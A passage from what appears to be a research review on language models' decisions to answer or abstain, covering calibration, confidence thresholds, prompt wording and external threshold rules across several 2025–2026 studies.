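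The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through each possible route. They attributed 67% of the effect to confidence, meaning that steering moved probability between the abstention option and the four answers. They attributed another 26% to the decision policy, meaning that Gemma became more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence.

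The 67% is weaker evidence than it appears. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any of the four answers. The analysis measures the confidence route by the change in the gap between these same probabilities, so this route was bound to account for much of the effect. The vector has a similar problem, because the researchers also used that gap to sort questions into high and low confidence. It may therefore partly represent a leaning towards abstention instead of doubt about the answer.

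*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, largely avoids this objection. Kumaran built a vector for a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, by contrasting activations for answers with high and low stated confidence, recorded before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. Kumaran also removed the part of the vector shared with token-probability confidence. Steering towards low confidence still increased abstention. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained.

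### Telling the model which threshold to use

Phase 4 varied the confidence threshold for answering from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. The prompt instructed the model to judge privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to give the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. Otherwise it was to ask an "oracle" model for help, which counted as abstaining. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the confidence measured in phase 1 had about equal influence on whether it abstained.

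To see how far each model was from an ideal one, which would follow the threshold exactly, the researchers fitted a curve to its decisions. The curve gives an indifference point for each level of confidence, which is the instructed threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain:

indifference point = shift + scale × confidence

An ideal model has a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, so its indifference point equals its confidence. GPT-4o had a shift of −97.6 and a scale of 1.80, so at 80% confidence its indifference point was −97.6 + 1.80 × 80, or about 46%. When told to answer if it was more than 46% sure, GPT-4o abstained about half the time on questions where it was 80% sure.

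A third number, the policy temperature, measures how gradually a model switches from answering to abstaining. GPT-4o switched very gradually, with a policy temperature of 31 percentage points. According to the fitted curve, at 80% confidence it would abstain 24% of the time with a threshold of 10%, 53% with a threshold of 50%, and 80% with a threshold of 90%. An ideal model would never abstain at the first two thresholds and always abstain at the third.

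| Model | Shift | Scale | Policy temperature | Indifference point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −97.6 | 1.80 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.0 | 0.66 | 16.6 | 54% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −52.3 | 1.49 | 29.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −8.5 | 1.05 | 39.3 | 76% |

The indifference points in this table leave out the part of the fitted model that depends on a question's difficulty. Without it, DeepSeek looks nearly ideal, and the researchers describe it as essentially well calibrated. Including it for a question of average difficulty moves DeepSeek's point to about 96%, which means DeepSeek answers too readily. Gemma's point rises to about 62%, and the other two change little.

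These results contradict only part of the RiskEval conclusion. In these four models, uncertainty does affect the decision to answer, and an instruction can shift that decision. But a model can act on its confidence and still use the wrong threshold for the stakes, as GPT-4o did here. Kumaran and colleagues also stated the threshold directly and attached no points to errors, whereas in RiskEval the model had to work out the threshold from a penalty. A model could therefore respond to every instruction in phase 4 and still not adjust its decisions to a penalty of 100.

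Each 10-point increase in the confidence threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1.1 percentage points, so a user who asked for answers above 90% confidence would not have got answers that were right 90% of the time.

### What stated confidence measures

Stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether an answer was right, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token-probability confidence. But it was a good predictor of abstention, even after the researchers accounted for token-probability confidence. For GPT-4o in phase 2, adding stated confidence to the other predictors raised the measure of fit from 0.153 to 0.215. It also improved the predictions for the other three models, in both phase 2 and phase 4.

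The decision to abstain seems to depend partly on a factor that stated confidence reflects but token probabilities don't, and that has little to do with whether the answer is correct. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this factor comes from a separate evaluation of the model's own answer. They also looked for a hidden signal of correctness in Gemma's activations just before it answered. The activations helped predict abstention beyond the two confidence measures, but a signal trained to pick out correct answers added nothing, so Gemma doesn't appear to be using better information about when it is right.

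Kumaran tested this further with eight models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, and was told only afterwards that it could send the answer to a fictitious user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This could be a statistical effect. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below a fixed level, its decisions will match that confidence closely, even if the confidence is an honest but noisy estimate of correctness.

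To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence explained by token-probability confidence in the four models that answered without reasoning first. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In Gemma 4, activations recorded straight after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer.

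A model's stated confidence and its decisions may both come from the same readiness to commit, so a match between them is weak evidence of good judgement. These experiments didn't vary the penalty for an error, so they don't show whether that readiness falls when the penalty rises.

### Other models and other tasks

The four-phase study covers a narrow set of conditions. All its questions were multiple choice, and the models didn't reason before answering. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. For Gemma's phase 4 results, they used the one prompt out of 20 that made it abstain most. These choices make sense for studying how abstention works, since a model that never abstains provides no data, but they prevent the study from showing how many models use their confidence this way, or how often they do so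 under ordinary prompts.

Kumaran's follow-up removes two of these limits by including four reasoning models and using free-form questions from HLE as well as multiple-choice ones. In all 16 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, the model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models' self-knowledge without asking them to report their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model saw how a teammate had done on 50 questions, then chose whether to answer a new question itself or pass it to the teammate. The aim was to maximise the team's correct answers, so the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is lower than the teammate's accuracy, which serves as the threshold t.

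Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, so they responded to the threshold. They were much worse at choosing which questions to delegate. Ackerman measured the correlation between answering a question in the game and having got it right in an earlier test, controlling for surface signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Surface signs of difficulty often predicted the choice at least as well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than either member would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

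OpenAI's models tended to answer too often, GPT-5 most of all, and some models tended not to delegate even to a teammate who had been right every time. Ackerman suggests that post-training may have caused this. That is consistent with Wang and colleagues' explanation that the flat curves come from a built-in tendency to answer.

Newer models vary widely. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Eight withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 39 percentage points, and GPT-5.4, by 28. Five others, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept almost every answer. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew almost all of its answers, although nearly all were right. Cacioli ran each model only once, so the exact figures may not be stable. The task also seems to matter, because Gemini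 3 Flash was one of the models that withheld wrong answers more often in Kumaran's experiment.

In another task, Cacioli let models choose whether to answer directly, take a hint first, or decline. A correct direct answer earned one point, a correct answer after a hint earned half a point, and declining earned a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli treats as a failure to regulate their behaviour. But taking a hint earns at most half a point, so a model should answer directly whenever it is more than 50% sure. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.91 points per question, so it was probably more than 50% sure on nearly all of them.

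Some models seem to make reasonable decisions based on bad estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models accepted or rejected contracts in a way consistent with maximising expected utility, given their own estimates of success. Expected utility, unlike expected value, allows for risk aversion, which many of the large models showed. The models still made poor choices because they overestimated their chances of success.

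In other cases the estimates are informative but the model doesn't act on them. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chance of success before and after solving a problem. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer when their ratings were low. The researchers then wrote a program that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings to decide when the model should try again, and told the model what it had doubted about its earlier attempts. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Combining four attempts at every question reached only 53.7% and cost almost twice as much, so the gain didn't come from extra attempts alone.

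## Which step of the decision fails?

To act on the stakes, a model has to work out an answer, estimate the chance that it is right, compare that estimate with the threshold, and then give the answer or abstain accordingly. A failure at any of these steps could produce a flat abstention curve, so the curve alone can't identify which step failed. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take their flat curves as evidence that models don't apply thresholds that depend on the penalty. To find the step that fails, researchers have supplied the result of a step in the prompt or chosen payoffs that make the step unnecessary.

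### The same payoffs in an exam and a gamble

Wu and colleagues gave GPQA questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro under six sets of payoffs, in which refusing always scored 0. In the harshest set, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Answering could never score higher than refusing, so a model should have refused every question and didn't need to estimate q to do so. Gemini refused 6% of the questions, GPT-4o 7% and Claude 42%.

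The researchers then removed the exam question and kept the payoffs. The new prompt described four identical boxes, one with a prize inside, and let the model open one or leave them all shut. The chance of success is 0.25, so the model only has to work out whether opening a box is worth the risk. To get a refusal rate, they wrote 100 versions of the prompt, some with doors, curtains or cards instead of boxes.

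| Points for a correct / wrong choice | Refused, exam questions | Refused, gamble | Best policy in the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 6–42% | 93–99% | refuse |
| 1 / −8 | 5–22% | 97–100% | refuse |
| 1 / −4 | 4–16% | 98–100% | refuse |
| 4 / −1 | 4–6% | 2–8% | open a box |
| 8 / −1 | 3–6% | 0–5% | open a box |
| 1 / 0 | 1–2% | 0% | open a box |

Wu and colleagues examined whether the gap arose because the models couldn't calculate expected values or because they could but didn't do so on exam questions. They read 100 of the exam replies and found an expected-value calculation in only four, all of them correct. In the other 96, the model judged the risk by intuition. In the gamble, 95 of 100 replies contained the calculation. The researchers concluded that the models have the separate skills but fail to combine them in one reply when the task also requires scientific knowledge and an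 estimate of confidence.

The experiment is good evidence that these models can reason about expected value, but weaker evidence that combining skills is the problem, because the gamble differs from the exam in other ways. An exam question prompts a model to answer, and the model has often worked out an answer before it considers refusing. Overconfidence also makes the exam look safer than the gamble. Under the harshest payoffs, a model that thinks it has a 95% chance of being right expects to lose only 0.05 points by answering, whereas opening a box loses 0.75 on average. The built-in tendency to answer that Wang and colleagues propose could therefore produce much the same gap.

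A later version of the paper by Wu and colleagues includes two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but no newer ones. On GPQA, with 1 point for a correct answer and 8 points deducted for a wrong one, o3-mini scored −1.74 when given the payoffs and −1.69 without them. R1 scored −1.41 with the payoffs and −1.68 without them. Refusing every question would have scored 0. Both models did much better when the researchers split the steps into separate prompts.

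### Supplying the numbers

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) broke the comparison into smaller parts. Seven open-weight models chose between answering a question themselves and consulting an expert for a deduction in points. The deduction applies whether or not the expert is right, so the expected score from consulting is the expert's accuracy minus the deduction. In one test, the prompt contained no question and gave only the two accuracies and the deduction. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time shouldn't give up 0.3 points to consult an expert who is right 80% of the time, because its expected score would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6.

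The models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But they chose the better action in only 58.5–69.0% of cases, on a test where always choosing the same action scores 50%. When the prompt stated the two expected scores, they chose the better action in 83.4–99.7% of cases. Most of the failure therefore came from turning accuracies and costs into expected scores. However, the researchers had switched off reasoning and asked for an immediate choice, so the models couldn't write out this short calculation. Wu and colleagues' models did write out their reasoning, which may be why they handled the gamble so well.

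Supplying numbers helped much less when the models also had a question to answer. When the prompt stated what consulting was worth, raising the penalty for consulting from 0 to 0.1 points still made all seven models consult more often rather than less often, by 0.7–12.0 percentage points. In another version, three models received a table with their own confidence and the value of consulting. In the main setting, the table lowered the accuracy of their own answers by 5.6–35.6 percentage points, while unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect. Information meant for the decision therefore interfered with answering the question, which fits the idea that models struggle to combine the steps.

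These models also made a mistake that a general tendency to answer can't explain. At the highest cost, even a correct answer from the expert left a model with −0.5 points, while answering alone could never score below 0. Yet all seven models consulted the expert, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%. The group excludes models that almost always answer alone, because You et al. kept only models that consulted between 5% and 95% of the time when help was free.

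In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) distinguished errors in weighing a probability against costs from changes in the probability estimate itself. They asked six small models, versions of Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5, for the probability of an event such as a student dropping out. In a fresh conversation, they repeated the evidence, added the cost of each kind of error, and asked for both a probability and a decision. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the best policy is to offer support whenever the risk is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

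When the models replied without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Random choices would have contradicted it half the time. With step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to 5–8% for Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models, but it was still 15–50% for the smaller models. The comparison is therefore an obstacle for small models, and reasoning largely removes it for some of them.

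The estimated probability that a student would drop out also changed with the costs, which have no bearing on it. In direct replies, the typical shift was 0.16–0.24 beyond what random variation would produce, and reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. In RiskEval, stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, so the shift may be specific to small models or to this kind of task.

### How wording changes abstention

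A model can only follow a threshold if it treats abstaining as a possible reply, and whether it does depends heavily on the prompt. Moon tested 12 checkpoints, from three stages of training for each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The "I abstain" line affected these checkpoints far more than the threshold did. Even without a scoring rule, it raised average abstention from 4% to 54%.

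Moon tried other wordings on the same 500 questions. All but one of them stated or implied a threshold of 0.75.

| Wording | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' rule, plus a request for a short reply | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule alone | 20% |
| A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer | 24% |
| Scores for all three outcomes, with "I don't know" as the abstaining reply | 35% |
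| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The plain instruction to answer only when more than 75% sure produced half as much abstention as the original rule, though both set the same threshold. Simply allowing "I don't know" as an answer produced more abstention than any version of the rule without the "I abstain" line.

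Moon's experiment can't fully explain why that line has such a strong effect, because the line both names the abstaining reply and restricts the format. Restricting the format alone doesn't seem to be the cause, since asking for a short reply lowered abstention. Naming the reply isn't enough either, because the penalty wording also mentions "I don't know" and produced only 24% abstention.

Moon cites three other 2026 studies with related results. In one, adding an "Unknown" option increased abstention on true/false questions. In another, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. Wording also affected decisions to consult an expert. When You et al. added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, five of their seven models consulted more often, by 0.7–23.0 percentage points, although the payoffs had not changed.

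### Declining at a low threshold, then answering at a higher one

A researcher can catch some failures to follow the threshold without knowing what a model believes. Suppose a model declines a question at t = 0.5. If it is following the rule, it must think its chance of being right is below 50%, so it should also decline the question at t = 0.9. If it answers at 0.9, no single level of confidence can justify both decisions. Moon calls such decisions non-monotone.

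Moon asked the same 1,000 questions at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, without the "I abstain" line. On average, a checkpoint's decisions were non-monotone on 13.5% of questions, ranging from 1.4% for an early OLMo 2 checkpoint to 40.1% for the released version of OLMo 3.

A model can get a low figure without following the threshold, because answering everything or declining everything passes the check perfectly. OLMo 2's figures are probably low because it answered almost every question, abstaining on only about 3–5% at t = 0.75.

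With the "I abstain" line, decisions were non-monotone on only 0.2–7.6% of questions across the checkpoints. Here the flat curve could come from a model that follows the rule but greatly underestimates its chance of being right. At t = 0.5, the released OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, as it should if it believed that chance was below 50% on nearly all of them. But the models' P(True) contained better information. After Moon adjusted it against known answers, it exceeded 0.5 on an average of 46% of the questions, and the models answered 71% of those correctly.

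The check assumes that the stated threshold doesn't change the model's confidence. Moon's experiment can't rule out such a change, and the shifts that Yamin and colleagues measured make it a serious possibility. A model whose confidence rose with the threshold could fail the check because of a fault in its confidence estimate, even if it compared that estimate with the threshold correctly every time.

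### Supplying the probability of being right

Moon also tested the comparison by itself. Moon showed a model its own answer to a question, the stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 80%, for example, the model should answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. The model only has to compare the stated probability with t, which requires no arithmetic.

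Moon scored the responses using the probability the model assigned to giving the answer:

probe score = average drop at stated probabilities of 60, 70, 80 and 85% − average drop at 20, 40 and 95%

Each drop is the fall in that probability when t rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A model that follows the rule perfectly has a drop of 1 at 60–85%, where the right decision changes from answering to abstaining, and a drop of 0 at 20, 40 and 95%, where the right decision stays the same. It therefore scores 1, and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

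That number may overstate the failure, because the score also falls when a model switches gradually from abstaining to answering. A model with exactly the right thresholds would score about 0.22 if it switched as gradually as the released OLMo 3, and only about 0.05 if its switch were half as steep. The released OLMo 3 scored 0.093. When t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the stated probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain rose from 55% to 68%, only about a third as much as it should have.

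The models probably don't fail because they can't compare numbers. SmolLM3's three checkpoints scored 0.02–0.04 on the probe, yet SmolLM3 was one of seven models that picked the larger of two numbers almost perfectly in a study by You and colleagues. But a model might not rely on the probability stated in the prompt. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the stated probability, so for them the probe doesn't isolate the comparison. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so its low score is better evidence that the comparison itself failed.

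When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the percentages, the average score rose to 0.182. The three Tulu 3 checkpoints improved most, from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. This resembles the exam and gamble results, in which models reasoned better about a bare bet than about their own answers. Moon used only one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold, so the exact figures could change with the wording.

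### Larger models

Some larger models did better on the probe but still hardly changed how often they abstained. The table compares Moon's results for seven released models. The third column gives the change in abstention, in percentage points, when t rose from 0.5 to 0.9 with the "I abstain" line in the prompt. The last column gives the AUROC of P(True), which measures how well P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones.

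| Model | Probe score | Change in abstention | AUROC of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.09 | +0.2 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.13 | +0.8 | 0.74 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.4 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.25 | +0.6 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | −0.6 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.46 | +3.4 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.31 | +2.6 | 0.85 |

Qwen3-14B's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones well, so the model had a usable estimate, and it responded to the threshold when the prompt supplied a probability. But when it had to decide about its own answers, its abstention rate rose only from 63% to 66%. Wu and colleagues' hypothesis predicts this pattern, in which the separate abilities are at least partly present but have little effect together. Qwen3-14B doesn't seem to rely on its stated confidence either. It reported at least 90% confidence in 87% of its answers when Moon told it never to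 abstain, yet it declined about two-thirds of the questions once the prompt included the "I abstain" line.

The probe used only 20 questions for the models outside the original 12 checkpoints, and Moon gives no margins of error for those scores. The study covers only short factual questions and open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The 12 checkpoints come from four related training recipes, so they are not 12 independent tests. Most of the models replied without reasoning first. One exception, OLMo 3 Think, abstained on 35% of questions at t = 0.75 and 38% at t = 0.9, but with 100 questions that difference could easily be chance.

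No study has yet run the same step-by-step tests on the strongest current models. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models on a mix of answerable questions and questions that a model should refuse, for example because of a false premise. In all four models compared at different reasoning settings, reasoning improved answers but made correct refusals less common. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 77% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 61% without reasoning, but correctly refused only 63% of the others, down from 79%. Recognising a false premise is a different task from comparing confidence with a threshold, so this result can't show which step fails. But it suggests that improving the first step, answering the question, won't automatically fix the decision to abstain.

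### How to count and report abstentions

Moon's results also depend on what counts as an abstention. The main grader, a language model, judged whether each reply attempted an answer. An alternative rule counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know". Under this rule, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 almost never abstained without the "I abstain" line, and their non-monotone decisions fell to at most 2.3% of questions, while OLMo 3's stayed at 32–54%. The main grader is more trustworthy, since it agreed with checked labels on 97% of a random sample, versus 84% for the phrase rule. The low score on the probe doesn't depend on the choice of grader, because Moon read it directly from the models' output probabilities.

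Judging whether a model declines the right questions was harder. Moon compared each checkpoint's abstentions with an equal number chosen by lowest P(True). Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints gave up about seven more correct answers per 100 abstentions than that ranking would have. But this figure fell to one or rose to 15, depending on how Moon handled questions whose answers changed between prompts. The results also varied so much between checkpoints that some gave up fewer correct answers than the ranking would have.

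Moon recommends that evaluators report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the stated threshold, which questions it answers, and how they counted abstentions. Checking whether decisions follow the threshold requires testing the same questions with at least two thresholds. Assessing which questions a model answers requires a comparison at equal coverage, so that a model doesn't look more selective simply because it answers less.

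## Can prompts or an outside rule make the decision for a model that is not retrained?

If a model can answer questions, estimate its confidence and reason about bets, but fails to combine the three, a developer may not need to retrain it. A better prompt could lead the model through the decision, or a short program could decide for it by comparing its confidence with a threshold. Prompts have raised scores in several studies, though often not above what a model would score by never answering. A program always applies the threshold correctly, so its success depends on how good the model's confidence estimates are.

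### Telling the model how to decide

In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues told models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough, to avoid the penalty. Abstention, stated confidence and policy consistency stayed almost the same on all three benchmarks. The researchers conclude that simple prompt engineering can't easily override the tendency to answer. One instruction is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as it left each model to work out what "confident enough" meant at each penalty. Other wordings, such as Moon's "I abstain" line, have changed abstention a great deal.

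Wu and colleagues gave more detailed guidance in two forms. The first was a single prompt with instructions to answer the question, rate confidence in the answer, and then reason about expected value. The second was prompt chaining, which uses a separate call to the model for each step. The first call contains only the question, with no mention of payoffs. In the second, the model rates its confidence in that answer, and in the third it chooses between answering and refusing, given that confidence and the payoffs. The last call is therefore close to the pure gamble, which the same models handled well.

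The table gives average scores for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with three phrasings of each prompt. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The column headings give the points for a correct and a wrong answer. Refusing earns 0, and a perfect score is 1.

| Prompt | MedQA, 1 / −8 | MMLU, 1 / −8 | GPQA, 1 / −8 | GPQA, 4 / −1 | GPQA, 8 / −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
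| Payoffs not given | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Payoffs given | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Payoffs and list of steps | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Prompt chaining | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Listing the steps gave no consistent gain, but chaining helped a great deal when errors were heavily penalized. With chaining, models wrote out an expected-value calculation far more often. They also answered more accurately on average, and their confidence was better calibrated on two of the three datasets. The second call worked best when it included only the letter of the chosen answer. When it also included the model's reasoning, the model became more overconfident, and the final score was lower in 10 of 12 comparisons.

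Even so, the average GPQA score of −1.31 is far below the 0 a model would get by refusing every question. GPT-4o's results suggest that overconfidence is the reason. With chaining, it scored −0.05 at a penalty of 8 but −1.12 at a penalty of 4, although the smaller penalty should be easier to handle. The confidence threshold for answering is 0.89 at a penalty of 8 and 0.8 at a penalty of 4. If GPT-4o's confidence in most of its answers fell between those two values, it would refuse at a penalty of 8 and answer at a penalty of 4. It was right on only about 52% of GPQA questions, which is well below the 0.8 threshold, so answering was a mistake. If this explanation is right, chaining corrected how GPT-4o compared its confidence with the threshold but did not reduce its overconfidence.

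Chaining also helped reasoning models. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, o3-mini's score rose from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23, but both again stayed below 0.

Chaining slightly lowered scores when the penalty for errors was low, because models still refused some questions where even a blind guess was worth making. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases. That would work, but a person or program would then have to recognise that the stakes are low, which is part of what the model was supposed to do.

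### Paying the model to abstain

In most of these tests, abstaining earns nothing. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that offer points for it. The main prompt gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The model must also state its confidence, and the prompt lists five principles about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity. When the model abstains, it must still give its best guess, so the researchers can check whether it declined questions it would have got wrong.

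They also changed one payoff at a time by a factor of 100, without the five principles. The model was GPT-5 mini and the questions came from PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and things. If a correct answer earns R points, a wrong one loses β and abstaining earns γ, a model should answer when

q > (β + γ)/(R + β)

| Correct / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Questions answered | Errors withheld | Wrong among answers given |
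|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 48% | 41.8% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 0.994 | 69% | 47% | 42.5% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.014 | 75% | 40% | 44.5% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | never answer | 43% | 78% | 28.5% |

The thresholds, and the shares of questions answered in the last two rows, are derived from the paper's other figures. "Errors withheld" is the share of wrong answers that the model held back by abstaining.

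Multiplying the penalty by 100 had almost no effect, as in RiskEval, while multiplying the reward for abstaining cut the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 69% to 43%. Zong and colleagues conclude that the abstention reward has a much stronger effect than the penalty. But the model wasn't following the payoffs in either case. When "I don't know" earns 40 points and a correct answer earns 1, abstaining is always the better choice, yet the model still answered more than 40% of the questions.

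Smaller changes support the same conclusion. With a penalty of 1, mentioning a reward of 0.2 for abstaining lowered the share of questions answered from 85% to 69%. Raising that reward to 0.8, which moves the confidence threshold for answering from 0.6 to 0.9, lowered the share only to 65%. Moon interprets these results as showing that whether abstaining is rewarded matters more than the size of the reward. GPT-5 mini ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so it had little opportunity to calculate a threshold, and it might have responded better to the rewards with more reasoning.

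Adding the five principles improved the model's choices. It answered 56% of questions instead of 69%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 41.8% to 35.5%. Its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.34 points per question, which is still below the 0.40 it would have earned by saying "I don't know" every time.

Zong and colleagues also compared this prompt with an outside rule that ranks answers by stated confidence and keeps as many as the prompt does. The rule did better for GPT-5 mini, with 32.3% of the kept answers wrong. The prompt did slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and clearly better for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B, a small older model, accounts for most of the average improvement the paper reports.

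### A threshold outside the model

With an external threshold, a program makes the final decision instead of the model. The model always gives an answer and a confidence score. The program calculates the threshold t from the penalty and shows the answer only if the score is higher than t.

Suppose a nurse asks how long a vaccine can be kept out of the fridge, and the model answers with a stated confidence of 85%. At λ = 4 the threshold is 80%, so the program shows the answer. At λ = 10 the threshold is 90.9%, so the program replaces the same output from the model with "I don't know".

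Suppose that, in earlier tests, the model was right on only 60% of the answers it gave with 85% confidence. The program can recalibrate by replacing 85% with 60% before it applies the threshold. It then withholds the answer at λ = 4 but would show it at λ = 1.

Wang and colleagues applied an external threshold to the stated confidence in their RiskEval results, without recalibrating that confidence. The table gives normalised utility (the average score divided by 1 + λ) for penalties of 10 and above.

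| Model | HLE, model decides | HLE, rule decides | GPQA Diamond, model decides | GPQA Diamond, rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 |

The rule improved every model's score on HLE, but all ten still scored below 0, which a model would get by never answering. The gains are weak evidence that the models' confidence was informative, because randomly withholding about 84% of GPT-5-mini's answers would also have raised its score to about −0.087. GPT-5-nano probably came closest to 0 because it stated only about 50% confidence on average, so the rule withheld nearly all of its answers.

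On GPQA Diamond, where several models were better calibrated, the rule raised the scores of three of the ten models slightly above 0. Scores above 0 look tiny partly because a perfect score at λ = 10 is only 1/11, or about 0.09.

The rule can also lower a good model's score. GPT-5-nano was underconfident on GSM8K, so the rule withheld many correct answers and the score fell from 0.005 to 0.002.

### Adjusting the confidence first

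Moon tested a threshold on recalibrated P(True) with the 12 small open checkpoints from the wording experiments. Each checkpoint answered 500 questions under an instruction never to abstain, and Moon used questions with known answers to convert each answer's P(True) into a probability that it was correct. The conversion maps each level of P(True) to the share of correct answers near that level, with the constraint that a higher P(True) never maps to a lower probability. Moon fitted the conversion on four-fifths of the questions and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this five times so that no question's own label affected its probability.

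The table compares this rule with the prompt that included the "I abstain" line. Gains are measured in the version of the game where abstaining earns t.

| t | Coverage, prompt | Coverage, rule | Accuracy on answered questions, prompt | Accuracy on answered questions, rule | Gain over always abstaining, prompt | Gain over always abstaining, rule | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
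| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The prompt produced about the same coverage at every threshold, while the rule, by design, lowered coverage as the threshold rose. The rule's advantage was clear at t = 0.5, where the prompt made the checkpoints far too cautious, but at 0.75 the difference was small enough to be chance. When Moon compared the two at equal coverage, the rule wasn't clearly better for selecting which questions to answer, so most of its advantage came from setting a sensible number to answer.

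The last column shows the gain from a rule that answers exactly the questions the checkpoint got right. The external threshold achieved 39% of that gain at t = 0.5, 10% at 0.75 and 2% at 0.9. The shortfall comes from errors in the estimate, because the program always compares it with the threshold correctly.

Recalibration needs labelled questions that resemble the ones the model will face. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, the model answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored below always abstaining and 0.071 below the "I abstain" prompt. With the conversion fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the model abstained too often but still beat the prompt at t = 0.5. A likely reason is that PopQA has more obscure questions, so an answer with a given P(True) is less often right there. Someone has to check new answers to detect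 such a change.

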